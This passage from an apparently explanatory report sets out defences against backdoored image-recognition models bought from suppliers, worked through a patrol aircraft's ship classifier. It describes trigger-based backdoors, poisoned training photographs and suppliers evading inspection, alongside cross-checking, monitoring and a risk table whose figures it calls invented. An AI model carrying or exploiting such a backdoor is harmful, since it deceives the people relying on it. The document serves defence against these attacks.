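The remaining measures are meant for a recipient that will never be sure the model is free of backdoors. They work equally well whether a dishonest supplier or an outsider planted the backdoor, and the supplier has to reveal almost no secrets. But they make more work for the recipient and reduce the benefit it gets from the model.

One is to compare independent models. The eight agencies recommend this for higher-risk uses, because a compromised model may give noticeably different answers from the others. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying from several developers and letting their models check each other's work. Suppose two ship classifiers are each 95% accurate and make unrelated mistakes. On ordinary ships, exactly one of them will be wrong

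2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of the time, so the crew will have to look into about one ship in ten. In return, a marking that fools one model will usually produce a disagreement. The models must really be independent, however. If both suppliers started from the same public model or used the same poisoned pictures, both classifiers may call the warship a fishing boat. Bills of materials are useful here, because the recipient can compare them.

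Another arrangement is to give the model a narrow role, so that a wrong answer does less harm. One particularly useful rule is to let the model raise alarms but not dismiss them. A backdoor that hides warships then does much less damage, because the crew continues its usual search and treats the model's alarms as extra help. But if the model was meant to spare the crew from looking at thousands of fishing boats, this rule removes most of the benefit.

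Human confirmation works best when the person has a separate source of information, such as a radar echo or a report from another vessel. An analyst who sees the same picture with the model's label already on it may simply accept the label.

Monitoring means keeping a record of what the model received and answered, and checking a sample of it. If people label one picture in every 100 by hand, and a marked warship appears in 50 pictures, the chance that they check at least one of them is

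1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The discovery may come too late to help the first mission, but it could prevent the same failure in the next one. The agencies warn that the reference data for such comparisons must be clean, so the recipient should not get it from the supplier.

### A package for one image-recognition model

This example again uses the ship classifier on the patrol aircraft, which the supplier made by fine-tuning a public image model on its own photographs. We assume a 2% chance that the classifier contains a backdoor: 0.2% that somebody swaps the file in transit, 0.8% that an intruder or poisoned public data is to blame, and 1% that the supplier planted it. These probabilities and the effects of the first three steps below are invented. As in the earlier examples, inspection finds 90% of outsiders' backdoors but only 30% of those from a supplier that has prepared for it, and it wrongly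 flags 10% of clean models.

| After this step | Swapped file | Intruder or poisoned data | Supplier | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Signed file | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Bill of materials | 0% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Witnessed training | 0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Clean inspection | 0% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The supplier signs the model file and an officer delivers its hash in person, so the recipient can detect whether the file was swapped after signing. These checks don't detect problems introduced before signing, such as a backdoor.

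The bill of materials lists the public model and the outside datasets, so the recipient can check them for known problems. This halves the risk from outsiders but doesn't protect against the supplier, which could have lied in the list.

The two sides then repeat the fine-tuning on a sealed cluster, starting from a fresh copy of the public model. The recipient's engineers read the code and check a random sample of the photographs. The supplier can no longer edit the weights in secret, but it may still have put a few mislabelled ships among the unchecked photographs. The public model could also have an undiscovered backdoor.

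If an inspection of the finished weights finds nothing, the risk of a backdoor falls to about 0.3%, below the acceptance rule's 1% limit. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the supplier knew how to evade the inspection.

The recipient can also reduce the harm by training a small second model on its own photographs, using the supplier's model only to suggest which ships to examine first, and having the crew confirm anything important by radar. If the second model recognises 90% of warships and the orange cross doesn't affect it, a marked ship will get past both models one time in ten. The remaining danger is a trigger that fools both models when the crew is too busy to check.

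The supplier may not agree to all of this. If it refuses to allow witnessed training but hands over the weights, and an inspection finds nothing, the risk is about 0.8%, which is still just acceptable. If it delivers only a sealed device, the recipient can neither witness the training nor inspect the weights, and the risk stays at 1.4%. That is too high for full use but within the 2.4% limit for the restricted role described earlier. A supplier can therefore keep more secret if the recipient restricts the model's role.

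Updates are the weak point of the package. A new version every month for five years would mean 60 deliveries, and if each carried a 0.3% risk, the total risk could be as high as 18%. The recipient would have to repeat the checks each time, so it may prefer two well-tested versions a year to a new one every month.
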